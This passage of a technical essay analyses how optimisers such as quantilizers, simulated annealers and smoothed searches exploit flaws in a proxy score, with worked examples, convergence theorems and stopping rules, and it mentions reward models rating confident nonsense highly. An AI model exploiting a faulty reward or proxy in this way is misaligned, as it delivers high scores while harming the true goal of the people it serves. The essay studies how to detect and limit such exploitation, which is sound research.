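The guarantee also depends on the direction of the errors. According to the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization*, quantilizing gives the best guarantee if hidden losses can be arbitrarily large but there are no hidden gains. If the losses have a limit, plain maximisation may give a better one. If both hidden gains and losses may be unlimited, even a quantilizer can do arbitrarily badly, because it may miss rare solutions whose hidden benefits made the base distribution acceptable on average. In that case, only drawing from the base distribution itself is safe. The post also warns against subtracting a penalty for unusualness from the score and then taking the solution with the highest total, because this still selects a single solution, which may carry all the hidden loss.

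Repetition weakens the bound further. Ten successive choices from the top 10 per cent can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it would be without that selection. This fits MIRI's report that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a wider objection to limiting optimisation, which also applies to warm annealers. The paper acknowledges the intuition that finding exploits takes more optimisation than finding the intended behaviour. But it argues that limits on optimisation would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict an AI system's planning everywhere, including where the reward is accurate.

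In local search, how well a quantilizer works depends mostly on its base distribution. People use local search because good solutions are extremely rare among random ones. If one random layout in 10²⁰ is any good, a quantilizer that starts from random layouts must set f to about 10⁻²⁰ to be useful, and the bound c/f is then too large to be a meaningful guarantee. A base distribution of layouts that experienced engineers might draw would allow a much larger f. That distribution would also have to contain few exploits, so most of the protection would come from the engineers' knowledge rather than the random choice.

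## Whether cooling prevents exploitation or only delays it

In the running example, an annealer held below T = 0.434 spends more time at the exploit than at all 100 good solutions together. But engineers rarely hold the temperature constant. A cooling search passes through the range where the good solutions dominate before entering the range where the exploit does. The user gets the exploit only if the annealer can still cross barriers in that lower range.

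### How slow is slow enough

Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, worked out exactly how slowly an annealer must cool to be sure of reaching the top. Define the *depth* of a local optimum as the smallest drop in U that the search must accept on its way from there to a global optimum, and let d* be the greatest depth of any local optimum that is not itself global. Suppose the temperature at step k is

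T = c / ln(k + 1).

The probability that the annealer is at a global optimum then tends to 1 if and only if c is at least d*.

*Simulated annealing*, a 1992 review by Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, explains the result by counting attempts to escape.

1. An annealer at a local optimum of depth d* keeps trying to leave, and each attempt succeeds with probability of about exp(−d*/T).
2. With the schedule above, this probability is (k + 1)^(−d*/c) at step k.
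3. If c is at least d*, these probabilities add up to infinity over an endless run, so the annealer gets out again and again, and no local optimum can hold it for good.
4. If c is less than d*, they add up to a finite number, and the annealer may stay for ever.

If the depth is 4 and the annealer attempts the drop at every step, then with c = 4 the attempts succeed with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance that it is still inside after k steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1), which goes to zero as k grows. With c = 2, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the chance that it never leaves is exactly 1/2.

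The review's second argument shows what the annealer does as it cools. It uses stages at temperatures 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on instead of a smooth schedule. The stage at temperature 1/m lasts about exp(c m) steps, and the annealer needs about exp(d* m) steps at that temperature to settle into the Boltzmann distribution. If d* is 4 and c is 5, the tenth stage lasts about 22,000 times as long as necessary. If c is 3, it lasts only about 1/22,000 of the necessary time. A slow enough annealer therefore follows the Boltzmann distribution down to zero temperature, where only the highest score counts and the number of good solutions no longer matters.

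The global optimum in this theorem is that of U, and the proof does not use V. If the highest-scoring solution is an exploit, then under every schedule that meets Hajek's condition, the probability that the search is at that exploit tends to 1.

### The running example with c = 4

The good solutions have a depth of 4, so c = 4 is the smallest value that the theorem allows. The schedule reaches T = 0.434 at about step 10,000, because 4/ln 10,000 = 0.434. At that temperature the annealer accepts a drop of 4 about once in 10,000 tries.

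From then on the Boltzmann distribution gives the exploit more probability than the good solutions, ten times as much at step one million. But an annealer among the good solutions still has to leave them to reach the exploit. If every step were an attempt to leave, it would have an even chance of leaving between steps 10,000 and 20,000. If only one proposed move in 1,000 leads towards the exploit, doubling the length of the run gives it a 0.07 per cent chance of leaving, and an even chance would take a run 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long. The theorem still holds for this annealer, but no one could run it long enough to see the result.

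Moves out of the exploit die out much sooner than moves into it. Leaving means accepting a drop of 6, which has a probability of (k + 1)^(−1.5) at step k. Even an annealer that proposed this move at every step from the 10,000th onwards would have only a 2 per cent chance of ever leaving.

Changing c changes the outcome completely.

- With c = 2, the annealer reaches T = 0.434 after only 100 steps. If it is among the good solutions by then, its chance of ever leaving for the exploit is about one in 100,000, and the user gets a solution worth 8.
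- With c = 8, it doesn't reach that temperature until step 100 million, and by then it has had time for about 20 successful crossings. It is therefore still close to the Boltzmann proportions when the exploit draws level with the good solutions. At that point the expected V is −1. At step 10¹², the exploit has a 91 per cent share and the expected V is −8.4.

The barrier is 4 points high in both cases, and the faster schedule protects the user only because it leaves the annealer too little time to cross it.

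### The schedules that engineers use

Almost nobody cools this slowly. Robini and Reissman (2011), in *On simulated annealing with temperature-dependent energy and temperature-dependent communication*, call logarithmic cooling inefficient for most practical problems. If c is as large as the theorem requires, the search doesn't get cold in any reasonable time. Reducing c enough to make the search practical means it easily gets stuck at poor local optima.

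The usual alternative is geometric cooling, which multiplies the temperature by a constant at each step. It has no guarantee for an endless run, but Catoni (1992), in *Rough Large Deviation Estimates for Simulated Annealing*, justified it for finite runs, with a different schedule for each run length. As Robini and Reissman describe his result, the chance of missing the global optimum after N steps can't fall faster than about N^(−1/D), and suitable geometric schedules achieve this rate. D, the *difficulty* of the landscape, is the largest ratio, among non-optimal solutions, of a solution's depth to the gap between its score and the best score.

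In the running example, the good solutions have a depth of 4 and score 2 points less than the exploit, so D = 2. Making a long run a hundred times longer can therefore cut the chance of missing the exploit to a tenth at best. If the exploit scored 20 instead of 10, with the same barrier, D would be 1/3 and the chance could fall to a millionth of its former level. If it scored 8.5, D would be 8 and the chance could fall only to 56 per cent. With the same barrier, the further the exploit scores above the good solutions, the more a longer run can reduce the chance of missing it.

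These rates describe very long runs. According to the 1992 review, the constants in such estimates are often larger than the number of solutions, so the theory can't show that annealing is better than scoring every solution once. In the running example it is not better, because scoring all 10,101 solutions is certain to find the exploit.

For runs of ordinary length, we can calculate the probabilities step by step. Suppose a run starts among the good solutions at T = 1 and cools geometrically to T = 0.1, and the user takes the last solution. Suppose also that one proposed move in 1,000 again leads towards the exploit. One move in ten from the exploit then leads back, the rate that the Boltzmann proportions require. The calculation ignores the ordinary solutions, which hold only 3 per cent of the probability at T = 1.

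| Steps in the run | Chance of ending at the exploit | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| 1 million | 19% | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| 100 million | 52% | 9.0 | −1.4 |
| 10 billion | 87% | 9.7 | −7.7 |

The shortest run is practically frozen from the start. The others end with the Boltzmann proportions for temperatures of about 0.64, 0.43 and 0.31, which we can treat as the temperatures at which they froze. Roughly halving the freezing temperature, from about 0.64 to 0.31, took 10,000 times as many steps. Any safety a cooled search has comes from this slow decline. But very short runs don't solve the problem either, because a run that starts from a random solution needs time to find the good region.

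Strenski and Kirkpatrick (1991), in *Analysis of Finite Length Annealing Schedules*, observed freezing directly. They used search spaces small enough to calculate the exact probability of every outcome instead of sampling runs. One space had 200 solutions arranged in a line, with random energies between 0 and 1. They tuned logarithmic, linear and geometric cooling schedules for runs of 40, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 steps. Logarithmic cooling was the best for 40 steps and the worst for the longer runs, while linear and geometric cooling gave similar results. Under linear and geometric cooling, the average energy first approached its Boltzmann value, followed it down for a while, and then stayed above it as the search became too cold to keep up.

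None of the schedules got very close to the lowest energy in the space, 0.004. At the end, the probability was spread over between five and ten low-energy local optima. This supports the idea that finite runs stop short of the very top of the ranking, though 200 unrelated random energies are a poor model of a chip or a timetable, where neighbouring solutions have similar scores.

### Reheating and parallel tempering

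Engineers regard freezing as a defect, and one way they undo it is *reheating*, which raises the temperature again after the search gets stuck. If a user reheats the one-million-step run in the table to T = 1 each time it finishes, until it has cooled ten times, and keeps the best result by U, the chance of getting the exploit rises from 19 to about 88 per cent. A single run with the same total of ten million steps ends at the exploit only 33 per cent of the time, so most of the increase comes from selecting among the results by U.

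The best schedule for a given run length may include a rise in temperature. Strenski and Kirkpatrick computed optimal schedules of up to 70 steps for dividing an eight-node graph into two halves. For runs of up to 14 steps, plain hill climbing was best. In longer runs, the optimal schedule began with four steps at zero temperature, jumped to a high temperature, cooled gradually, and ended with eight to ten more steps at zero. They had expected the temperature to fall throughout. Their explanation is that a random starting solution is in effect infinitely hot, and cooling as hard as possible is the quickest way to bring it down to a sensible temperature.

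*Parallel tempering* goes further and avoids freezing altogether. It runs several annealers at different fixed temperatures and regularly considers swapping the solutions of two of them. For a cold annealer at temperature T₁ and a hot one at T₂, the probability of a swap is

min(1, exp((1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(U₂ − U₁))),

where U₁ and U₂ are the scores of their present solutions. The pair always swaps if the hot annealer has the higher score.

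Suppose the temperatures are 0.25 and 1. On its own, the cold annealer would almost never leave the good region. The hot one accepts the drop of 4 once in 55 tries, so it sometimes reaches the exploit. If the method proposes a swap while the hot annealer is at the exploit and the cold one holds a good solution, the swap always goes through and the cold annealer receives the exploit. The reverse swap, which would return a good solution to the cold annealer, is accepted only 0.25 per cent of the time. In the long run the cold annealer reaches its Boltzmann proportions and spends nearly all its time at the exploit, without ever having to cross the barrier itself.

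### Fresh noise and fixed error

So far, each solution has had a fixed score. Many real scores also contain *fresh noise*, measurement error that is drawn anew each time the search scores a solution, as when a simulation uses random weather. Several convergence proofs cover noisy scores, but they do not show that annealing tolerates a bad proxy.

To see what fresh noise does, add a normal error with standard deviation σ to each measured difference in score. For a drop that is large compared with the noise, the chance of acceptance rises by a factor of

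exp(σ²/2T²).

The factor is 1.13 when σ is half the temperature and 7.4 when σ is twice the temperature. Fresh noise therefore acts like extra heat, and because its effect depends on its size relative to T, a constant amount of noise matters more as the search cools.

Gelfand and Mitter (1989), in *Simulated Annealing with Noisy or Imprecise Energy Measurements*, proved that if the noise level σ shrinks faster than the temperature, the noisy annealer converges to the global optimum under the same schedules as the noise-free one. An engineer can shrink σ by scoring each solution several times and averaging, since n scorings divide σ by √n. Under Hajek's schedule, n must grow faster than (ln k)² at step k. This requirement is mild, because (ln k)² rises only from 85 at step 10,000 to 191 at step one million.

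Later proofs cover more kinds of noise but often require more scoring or slower cooling. *Convergence Rate of a Simulated Annealing Algorithm with Noisy Observations* (Bouttier and Gavra, 2019) reports that Gutjahr and Pflug extended the result in 1996 to noise more sharply peaked around zero than the normal distribution. They required the variance to fall faster than 1/k², where k is the step number, which means more than about a million scorings per solution by step 1,000. Bouttier and Gavra's own proof covers any bounded noise and lets the number of scorings grow as k^α for any positive α, provided that the search cools more slowly when α is small. At α = 2 the search converges almost as fast as it would without noise, and more scoring doesn't improve the rate.

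The algorithms in Prudius and Andradóttir's *Two Simulated Annealing Algorithms for Noisy Objective Functions* (2005) avoid the growing number of measurements. One of them keeps every past score of each solution and compares the averages, which become more accurate as the search returns to the same solutions. Both algorithms report the solution with the highest average. This is safer than recording the best single measurement because, as Gelfand and Mitter point out, one large error early in a run can leave the wrong solution on record permanently.

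All these methods converge to the solution with the highest expected score. Averaging removes error that varies between scorings, but not fixed error, which is the same each time. In the running example, suppose that each scoring also carries fresh noise with a standard deviation of 5. If we score the exploit, worth −10, and one good solution, worth 8, once each, the exploit scores higher 61 per cent of the time. If we score each of them 100 times and compare the averages, the exploit scores higher 99.8 per cent of the time, so the extra measurements make the search more likely to choose the worse solution.

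Gelfand and Mitter's theorem about non-random errors does not cover a faulty proxy. In their model, the error depends on the step of the search, not on the solution. At step k, the same number is added to whatever difference the annealer measures, and this number must shrink faster than the temperature. The exploit's error does not shrink, because it is 20 points at every step.

In *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization*, Gelfand and Mitter study a search on continuous problems that follows a measured gradient in ever smaller steps while adding random noise that gradually dies away. Their convergence theorem allows the random part of the measurement error to grow during the run, as long as its mean square grows more slowly than the number of steps, because errors in different directions cancel over many small steps. But the average error must shrink to zero. If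 a proxy's slopes are consistently wrong in some region, its average error never shrinks, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence to the optimum of V. Applied to U, the same theorem predicts convergence to the proxy's own optimum.

Both kinds of error can occur in one score. Bouttier and Gavra's example is planning an aircraft's trajectory for low fuel use and a short flight. The score depends on weather that nobody knows exactly in advance, and averaging over many simulated conditions accounts for that uncertainty. But the simulation relies on a drag coefficient and a maximum thrust interpolated from measurements. If the interpolation makes drag too low at some unusual combination of speed and height, every simulated flight there will appear to need less fuel than it really would, and running more simulations won't correct the error.

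### Prevention or delay

Cooling arguably prevents exploitation, because every real run is finite. At T = 0.434, a search needs about 10,000 attempts to accept a drop of 4, 100 million for a drop of 8 and 10¹² for a drop of 12. If an exploit lies behind a barrier of 12, a computer a thousand times faster makes little difference. The search also freezes at a temperature where the number of solutions still matters, so it tends to end in a broad region of good solutions rather than at a single higher peak. An engineer with a fixed compute budget will therefore get the exploit less often than a perfect optimiser would.

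This argument also requires that exploits be rare at the freezing temperature and that the search reach the good region first. Neither condition has anything to do with cooling. Freezing holds the annealer wherever it is. In the running example, it holds the annealer more firmly at the exploit, where escaping requires a drop of 6, than among the good solutions, where escaping requires a drop of 4.

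The opposing argument is that d* depends on the moves as well as the score, and engineers change the moves. In Strenski and Kirkpatrick's row of 200 solutions, the annealer could initially move only to the two adjacent solutions. Doubling the number of neighbours by also allowing moves of two places improved the results about as much as searching for 25 times as long. Prudius and Andradóttir found a similar effect on a grid of 2,500 solutions with two hills, about 4 and 7 points high, separated by a flat valley. Across 200,000 noisy scorings, searches that could jump to any cell did considerably better than those that could only step to an adjacent one. If the proxy is wrong about the higher hill, the same improvement would bring the bad result sooner. A single new move leading directly from the good region to the exploit would remove the barrier.

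The engineers can see only U, and more computing power, reheating and better moves all raise it, so they have good reason to adopt all three. Because cooling's protection disappears whenever someone improves the search, it is better described as a delay. The delay may still outlast the project if the barrier is high and nobody changes the moves, but the engineers usually don't know how high the barrier is, because they would need to know where the exploit is.

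An experiment could show whether cooling prevents exploitation or only delays it on a given problem. It would run the same search at several lengths, return the last solution each time, and measure V accurately on a sample of the results. In the running example, 50 runs at each length would return about one exploit at 10,000 steps, nine at one million and 26 at 100 million, so expected V would fall as U rose. If V instead holds steady as the runs get longer, the high-scoring solutions may be good, or no run may have been long enough to cross the barrier. Repeating the test with larger moves or with parallel tempering helps to separate these explanations, because both methods make barriers easier to cross. If V still holds steady, it is reasonable to trust longer runs of that search. If V drops, only the barrier had been preventing exploitation.

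## Stopping early without seeing the true goal

When a cooling annealer freezes before it reaches an exploit, it has stopped early by luck. To do this on purpose in the running example, an engineer would have to stop near T = 1.03, where expected V peaks at almost 6.6. The engineer couldn't find this peak from the average score, because U rises smoothly through that temperature. Gao and colleagues could see where over-optimisation began only because they had a gold model to score every text. Without one, an engineer needs a substitute for V: a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, a second proxy with different mistakes, or a small number of true measurements.

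### A limit on the proxy's error

Karwowski and colleagues study agents that move between states and choose an action in each. They represent a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, by how often the agent takes each action in each state. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it rises at a constant rate in one fixed direction. The achievable frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces, and θ is the angle between the directions in which U and V increase within this shape.

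A two-dimensional example shows why V turns down. Suppose U rises by 1 point per unit of distance straight up, and V rises at the same rate in a direction 30 degrees to the right of that. In open space, steepest ascent on U goes straight up and gains 0.87 points of V per unit. When the search meets a wall that leans to the left, it slides up along the wall. If the wall is at an angle φ above the horizontal, each unit of distance raises U by sin φ and changes V by sin(φ − 30°). At 37 degrees, U gains 0.60 and V still gains 0.12, but at 16 degrees, U gains 0.28 while V loses 0.24.

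V therefore falls when φ is smaller than θ. The engineer can't see V's direction, but she can measure sin φ, which is the gain in U per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this gain never increases along a path of steepest ascent, so the risk that V falls grows as the search goes on. This result leads to their stopping rule.

1. Choose an upper limit θ for the angle between U and V.
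2. Find G, the gain in U per unit of distance when no wall is in the way.
3. Before each move, divide the gain in U that it would bring by its length.
4. Stop at the first move for which this ratio is below G sin θ.

Of all the points on the path, this one has the highest worst-case V when V may point in any direction within θ of U. The rule is deliberately pessimistic. If V leaned 30 degrees to the left, following the wall at 16 degrees would raise V by 0.72 per unit, and the engineer who stopped there would miss that gain.

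To apply the rule to the running example, we treat the annealer's distribution over solutions as a policy that makes a single choice. The cosine of θ is then the correlation between U and V over all solutions, which is 0.97, so θ is about 14 degrees. G is the square root of the summed squared deviations of U from its mean, or 80.2, and the threshold G sin θ is 19.8. As the annealer cools slowly, its gain in expected U per unit of distance falls from 78 at T = 2 to 22 at T = 1.05 and 16 at T = 1. The rule stops the annealer at about T = 1.03, almost exactly at the peak of V. The stopping point is this close to the peak because the last gains in U come mostly from the exploit, which is nearly the worst case the angle allows.

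But this calculation used the true correlation. An engineer who compares U with V on 100 random solutions will miss the exploit 99 times out of 100. The engineer will then find a perfect correlation and set θ to zero, so the rule never stops the search and V falls to −10. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that with too small a θ, their method can do as badly as unrestrained optimisation. Too large a θ does much less harm here. Setting it to 30 degrees gives an expected V of 6.4, and even 60 degrees gives 5.3.

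They tested 30,400 combinations of environment and reward, including grid mazes, walks along a cliff edge, trees and randomly generated environments. V rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. They made their proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often an engineer's proxy would fail.

With the correct angle, the rule prevented every fall in V, but it also reduced true reward. The average loss ranged from 10 per cent in the random environments to 44 per cent on the cliff walks. Results varied widely, with a median loss of about 0.1 per cent in the random environments and a gain of as much as 60 per cent in one of the mazes. In about four cases out of five V never fell, so stopping early could only reduce reward or leave it unchanged.

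Karwowski and colleagues also propose a less wasteful version, in which the engineer measures the true reward more accurately when the search reaches the threshold. The improved proxy has a smaller θ, so the search can continue until it reaches the new threshold. They prove that this procedure ends at the optimum of V if the upper bound on θ shrinks to zero, but they don't test it. A chip has so many possible placements that even the distance between two distributions would be hard to estimate.

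### Agreement between two proxies

A second proxy can replace the assumption about θ. Joachim Buhmann introduced the idea in *Information theoretic model validation for clustering* (2010) for problems with noisy input data. Suppose an engineer has two noisy copies of the same data, such as travel times measured on two days. A route that is good on both days probably scores well because of the roads themselves, while one that is good on only one day may look good because accidents slowed the other routes.

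Buhmann, Dumazert and colleagues (2018), in *Posterior Agreement for Large Parameter-Rich Optimization Problems*, measure agreement by running an annealer on each copy at the same temperature. If p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities of solution x in the two Boltzmann distributions, the overlap is

Σ p₁(x)·p₂(x),

the chance that one draw from each annealer gives the same solution. At high temperatures the overlap is small because both distributions are spread over everything. At low temperatures it is small because each annealer has settled on the solution that its own noise favours. The rule is to stop at the temperature where the overlap is largest. (For random data, Buhmann and colleagues maximise the average of its logarithm.)

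In the running example, suppose a second proxy gives the ordinary and good solutions the same scores as the first proxy. It correctly scores the first proxy's exploit at −10, but it has an exploit of its own, which it scores at 10. The true value of this second exploit is also −10, and the first proxy scores it correctly.

| Temperature | Overlap | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
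| 2 | 0.0013 | 2.7 |
| 1.03 | 0.0081 | 6.6 |
| 0.94 | 0.0082 | 6.5 |
| 0.434 | 0.0025 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.00001 | −9.4 |

If both annealers divided all their time evenly among the 100 good solutions, the overlap would be 0.01. The overlap comes closest to this value at T = 0.94, slightly colder than the peak of V, and the engineer loses less than 0.1 points by stopping there. The curve is nearly flat between the two temperatures. Frank and Buhmann (2011), in *Selecting the rank of truncated SVD by Maximum Approximation Capacity*, report that the same criterion is usually flat around its maximum when they use it to decide how much detail to keep in a noisy data table. A coarse set of temperatures is therefore enough.

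On a large problem, few searches visit the same solution twice, so counting coincidences won't work. But the overlap also equals Z₁₂/(Z₁Z₂), where Z₁, Z₂ and Z₁₂ are the normalising constants for the first proxy, the second proxy and their sum, U₁ + U₂. The logarithm of each constant grows with 1/T at a rate equal to the average score in the corresponding search. The engineer can therefore cool three annealers together, one on each proxy and one on the sum. The overlap peaks when the average score in the search on U₁ + U₂ equals the sum of the other two averages.

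In the example, the third annealer holds good solutions and averages 16. The other annealers each reach an average of 8 at T = 0.94. Below that temperature, each averages more than 8, which it can do only by using an exploit that the other proxy rejects.

An earlier version of the method uses sets of solutions instead of probabilities. *Robust optimization in the presence of uncertainty* (2013) describes choosing at random among the solutions that are near-optimal for both proxies. If near-optimal means within 2 points of the top score, each proxy in the example has 101 near-optimal solutions. The 100 they share are all good, so the method always returns a solution worth 8. Under a stricter definition, the sets share no solutions, and the engineer can see that the two proxies give their highest scores to different solutions.

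The same approach can also stop a *greedy* algorithm, which builds a solution by making choices it never revisits. *Greedy MAXCUT Algorithms and their Information Content* (2016) considers algorithms that try to split a graph into two parts with as much edge weight as possible between them. After each step, the paper compares the sets of solutions still possible on two noisy copies of the graph, and it identifies the step at which their agreement is most informative.

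Buhmann and colleagues prove how the best temperature depends on the noise for two types of problem, a version of the graph-division task that Kirkpatrick used and a version of the problem of assigning objects to positions. In both, a solution's cost is a sum of many measured costs, and each copy adds independent noise to the same true costs. If γ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the true costs, the best temperature is proportional to

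(1 + γ²)/√(2 + γ²).

Noise as large as the signal raises it to 1.6 times its noise-free level, and noise twice as large raises it to 2.9 times that level.

However, stopping at this temperature need not improve V. Suppose the true costs and the noise are both normally distributed. The best estimate of a true cost then lies a fixed fraction of the way from the average cost to the measured one. Every solution in these problems sums the same number of costs, so the solution with the best measured total also has the best estimated true total. A perfectly cold search on one copy therefore has the highest expected V. The warmer search is more stable, in that its answers would have changed less if the noise had been different. Agreement between proxies helps V in the running example because the errors there are large, rare and separate.

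### When both proxies share an error

Now suppose the second proxy also gives the first exploit a score of 10. As the temperature falls to zero, the first annealer settles on this exploit, while the second splits its time equally between this exploit and its own. The overlap therefore keeps rising towards one half, so the rule selects the coldest possible search, which returns an exploit.

The scores don't have to match exactly. If the second proxy scores the first exploit at 9 and its own at 10, the overlap peaks at 0.032, nearly four times as high as when the errors were separate. The peak is at about T = 0.35, where the first annealer's expected V is −5.3. An engineer who took more agreement as a sign of better proxies would trust the worse result more.

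*Robust optimization in the presence of uncertainty* reports that its method detects copies that are too noisy or too dissimilar. A shared error makes the copies more similar, so this safeguard can't detect it. For example, two reward models trained on the same human judgements may both give high scores to confident nonsense, and two aircraft simulations may use the same faulty drag table. Combining several proxies into one score has the same weakness. Any number of proxies can share a mistake, so the engineer has to measure V itself to find it.

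### A held-out check on the true goal

Engineers can usually measure V for a few solutions, for example by building a prototype or asking an expert to read a text closely. If the search never uses these measurements, they can serve as a *held-out* check. Engineers run the search to several stopping points, measure V for a sample of outputs from each, and choose the stopping point with the highest average V.

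In the running example, averaging 50 measurements of V at T = 1 gives a standard error of about 0.65. This is far too large to distinguish T = 1.03 from T = 0.94, but those temperatures are almost equally good. It is easily small enough to distinguish either from T = 0.434, where expected V is −1. Unlike the other two rules, this one needs no assumption about the kind of error in the proxy.

This approach needs enough measurements of the true goal V to catch rare failures. If an exploit worth −1,000 makes up 1 per cent of the outputs, it lowers the average V by about 10 points, but a sample of 50 misses it 60 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it takes about 300 measurements. The measurements also have to capture V itself. If a persuasive text can fool the expert who rates it, the expert's ratings are another proxy.

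An engineer could instead let the search run cold, have a reviewer check each result, and rerun the search until the reviewer accepts one. Suppose the reviewer accepts every good solution but overlooks the exploit one time in ten. The review then improves the ratio of good solutions to exploits tenfold. At T = 1, the annealer returns about 14 good solutions for every exploit, and the ratio among accepted results rises to 135 to 1. At T = 0.25, it returns 30 exploits for every good solution, so accepted results still include three exploits for each good one. If some exploit fools the reviewer every time, each rerun is another chance for the search to return that exploit and have it accepted.

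### How repeated use wears out a check

Fresh measurements of V stay reliable however many are taken, but they require a lot of resources, so engineers often reuse a fixed set of test cases. Suppose 1,000 worthless solutions each have an even chance of passing each of 100 cases. On average they pass 50, but the highest scorer will pass about 66. If an engineer picks that one, the test cases become less useful as a check, because its score no longer predicts how it will do on new cases.

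A check becomes unreliable even faster when its results guide the search. For example, a student might know none of the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, but be able to submit as many answer sheets as he likes and see the total mark for each. He fills in 400 sheets at random, keeps those that score above 50, reverses every answer on those that score below 50, and takes a majority vote on each question. The kept and reversed sheets average about 54 per cent correct, so the vote gets about 94 questions right, though he has learned nothing that would help him with a different exam.

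Information theory gives a limit on this effect. If each case gives a score between 0 and 1, selection can raise the expected average score on n cases above its value on new cases by at most

√(I/(2n)),

where I is the information, in nats, that the selected solution carries about those particular cases. Choosing among k fixed options carries at most ln k nats. Picking one of 20 stopping points with 100 cases can therefore inflate the score by at most 0.12, and with 1,000 cases by at most 0.04. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.69 nats, so ten such answers can do about as much damage as one choice among 1,000 options. This is a reason to consult the check rarely, and to have whoever holds it report only whether a solution passed.

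The damage is greatest if the search starts using the test cases as its score. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) limits how much this can inflate the score when an annealer runs at a fixed temperature T and its score is the average over the cases. The annealer's output then carries at most 2/T nats of information about the cases. With 1,000 cases, the inflation is at most 0.1 at T = 0.1 and 0.32 at T = 0.01. At T = 0.001 the limit is 1, which is the whole range of the score, so it guarantees nothing. Zhu and Bu (2024), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm*, discuss an exact result in which the average inflation equals T times a symmetrised form of this information. The test cases therefore lose their value as a check more slowly in a warm search than in a cold one.

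### Warning signs during a run

Some recent theory uses the search's own record to estimate how far it has fitted itself to its data. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) draws on a formula from statistical mechanics that earlier research on generalisation seems to have overlooked. In the notation used here, with p for the Boltzmann distribution at temperature T and p₀ for the starting distribution,

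ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) = ∫ (U(x) − Ū(b)) db, from b = 0 to b = 1/T,

where Ū(b) is the average score at temperature 1/b. An engineer who records the average score throughout a slow cooling run can use it to calculate how much more likely the search has made any solution it returns.

In the running example at T = 1, the search has made the exploit 674 times as likely as in a random draw, and each good solution 91 times as likely. At T = 0.25, the factors are about 9,800 for the exploit and 3 for each good solution. A solution's factor stays small if the search was already averaging nearly as high a score at high temperatures, and grows large if the solution scores well above anything the search usually found as it cooled. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about individual outputs: the better a solution does on the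 sampled data, the larger the gap its theory allows between that result and the true one.

A large factor is a good reason to measure V before accepting a solution, but it doesn't prove that the solution is an exploit. If the example's highest-scoring solution were worth 10 instead of −10, its factor would be the same. Both works also define the true result as the average over new data scored the same way. New data can't reveal a fixed error, so the search can pass every such test while V falls.

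## Adding noise to the solution itself

An annealer's noise doesn't change any solution's score. A search can instead disturb each solution before scoring it, and look for a solution that scores well on average under such disturbances. Suppose a solution x is a list of d numbers, such as the measurements of a machine part or the weights of a neural network. The search then maximises the *smoothed* objective

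U_σ(x) = E[U(x + σε)],

where ε is a list of d independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the disturbance.

For a chip layout, a few random exchanges of circuits can replace σε. In the running example, suppose the search scores a solution unchanged half the time and after one random move the other half. No neighbour of the exploit scores above 4, so the exploit averages at most 7. A good solution with 90 per cent good neighbours averages at least 7.6, so the exploit is no longer the optimum.

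### Narrow and broad peaks

The effect is easiest to calculate for a peak shaped like a normal curve, with height h and width w:

U(x) = h·exp(−|x − c|²/(2w²)).

At the centre c, disturbing one coordinate multiplies the score by exp(−σ²ε²/(2w²)), which averages √(w²/(w² + σ²)). The coordinates are independent, so the d averages multiply, and the smoothed height is

h·(w²/(w² + σ²))^(d/2).

For example, a proxy objective might have three peaks in 10 dimensions, far enough apart not to overlap. The exploit has height 10, width 0.5 and a true value of −10. The good peak has height 8 and width 3, and the mediocre one has height 1 and width 20. For these two peaks, the true value equals the height.

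| σ | Exploit | Good peak | Mediocre peak | True value of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 1.0 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.0000001 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |

The good peak overtakes the exploit at σ = 0.11. At σ = 0.5, a typical disturbance moves the solution by σ√d, or about 1.6, which is more than three times the width of the exploit but half the width of the good peak. Too much noise flattens the good peak as well, and at σ = 3 the search selects the mediocre one.

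The effect of the noise depends heavily on the number of dimensions, d. With σ = 0.5, the exploit falls only to 7.1 in one dimension, while in 100 dimensions it practically disappears, but the good peak also falls to 2.0. To disturb solutions by the same total distance as d grows, σ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The effect also depends on the exploit's height. In 10 dimensions with σ = 0.5, an exploit of width 0.5 would still beat the good peak if its height were above 223.

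An annealer held at a fixed temperature also favours broad peaks, because they contain more solutions. For the two peaks in the table, it spends more time at the good peak than at the exploit only while T is above about 0.1. Cooling therefore removes the preference, whereas at σ = 0.5 the good peak remains the optimum of U_σ however thorough the search is. If an engineer reduces σ to zero at the end of a run, the exploit becomes the optimum again. A hill climber already on the good peak then stays there only because it can't cross the gap to the exploit.

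*Local entropy*, a measure from the physics of learning in neural networks, combines the two kinds of noise. One form of it is

T·ln E[exp(U(x + σε)/T)].

At high temperatures, local entropy is nearly the same as U_σ. At low temperatures, it depends mostly on the best solutions near x, even if they are rare. With σ = 0.5, the good peak scores 7.1 and the exploit 0.8 at T = 1, but at T = 0.1 the good peak scores 7.4 and the exploit 7.7. A high local entropy is therefore evidence of a broad peak only if T isn't too low.

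### Evolution strategies

Moving x changes how likely the search is to try each disturbed solution, but not how any of them scores. The probability density of a disturbed solution z is proportional to exp(−|z − x|²/(2σ²)). Its derivative with respect to x is the density itself times (z − x)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The slope of the smoothed objective is therefore

∇U_σ(x) = (1/σ)·E[U(x + σε)·ε].

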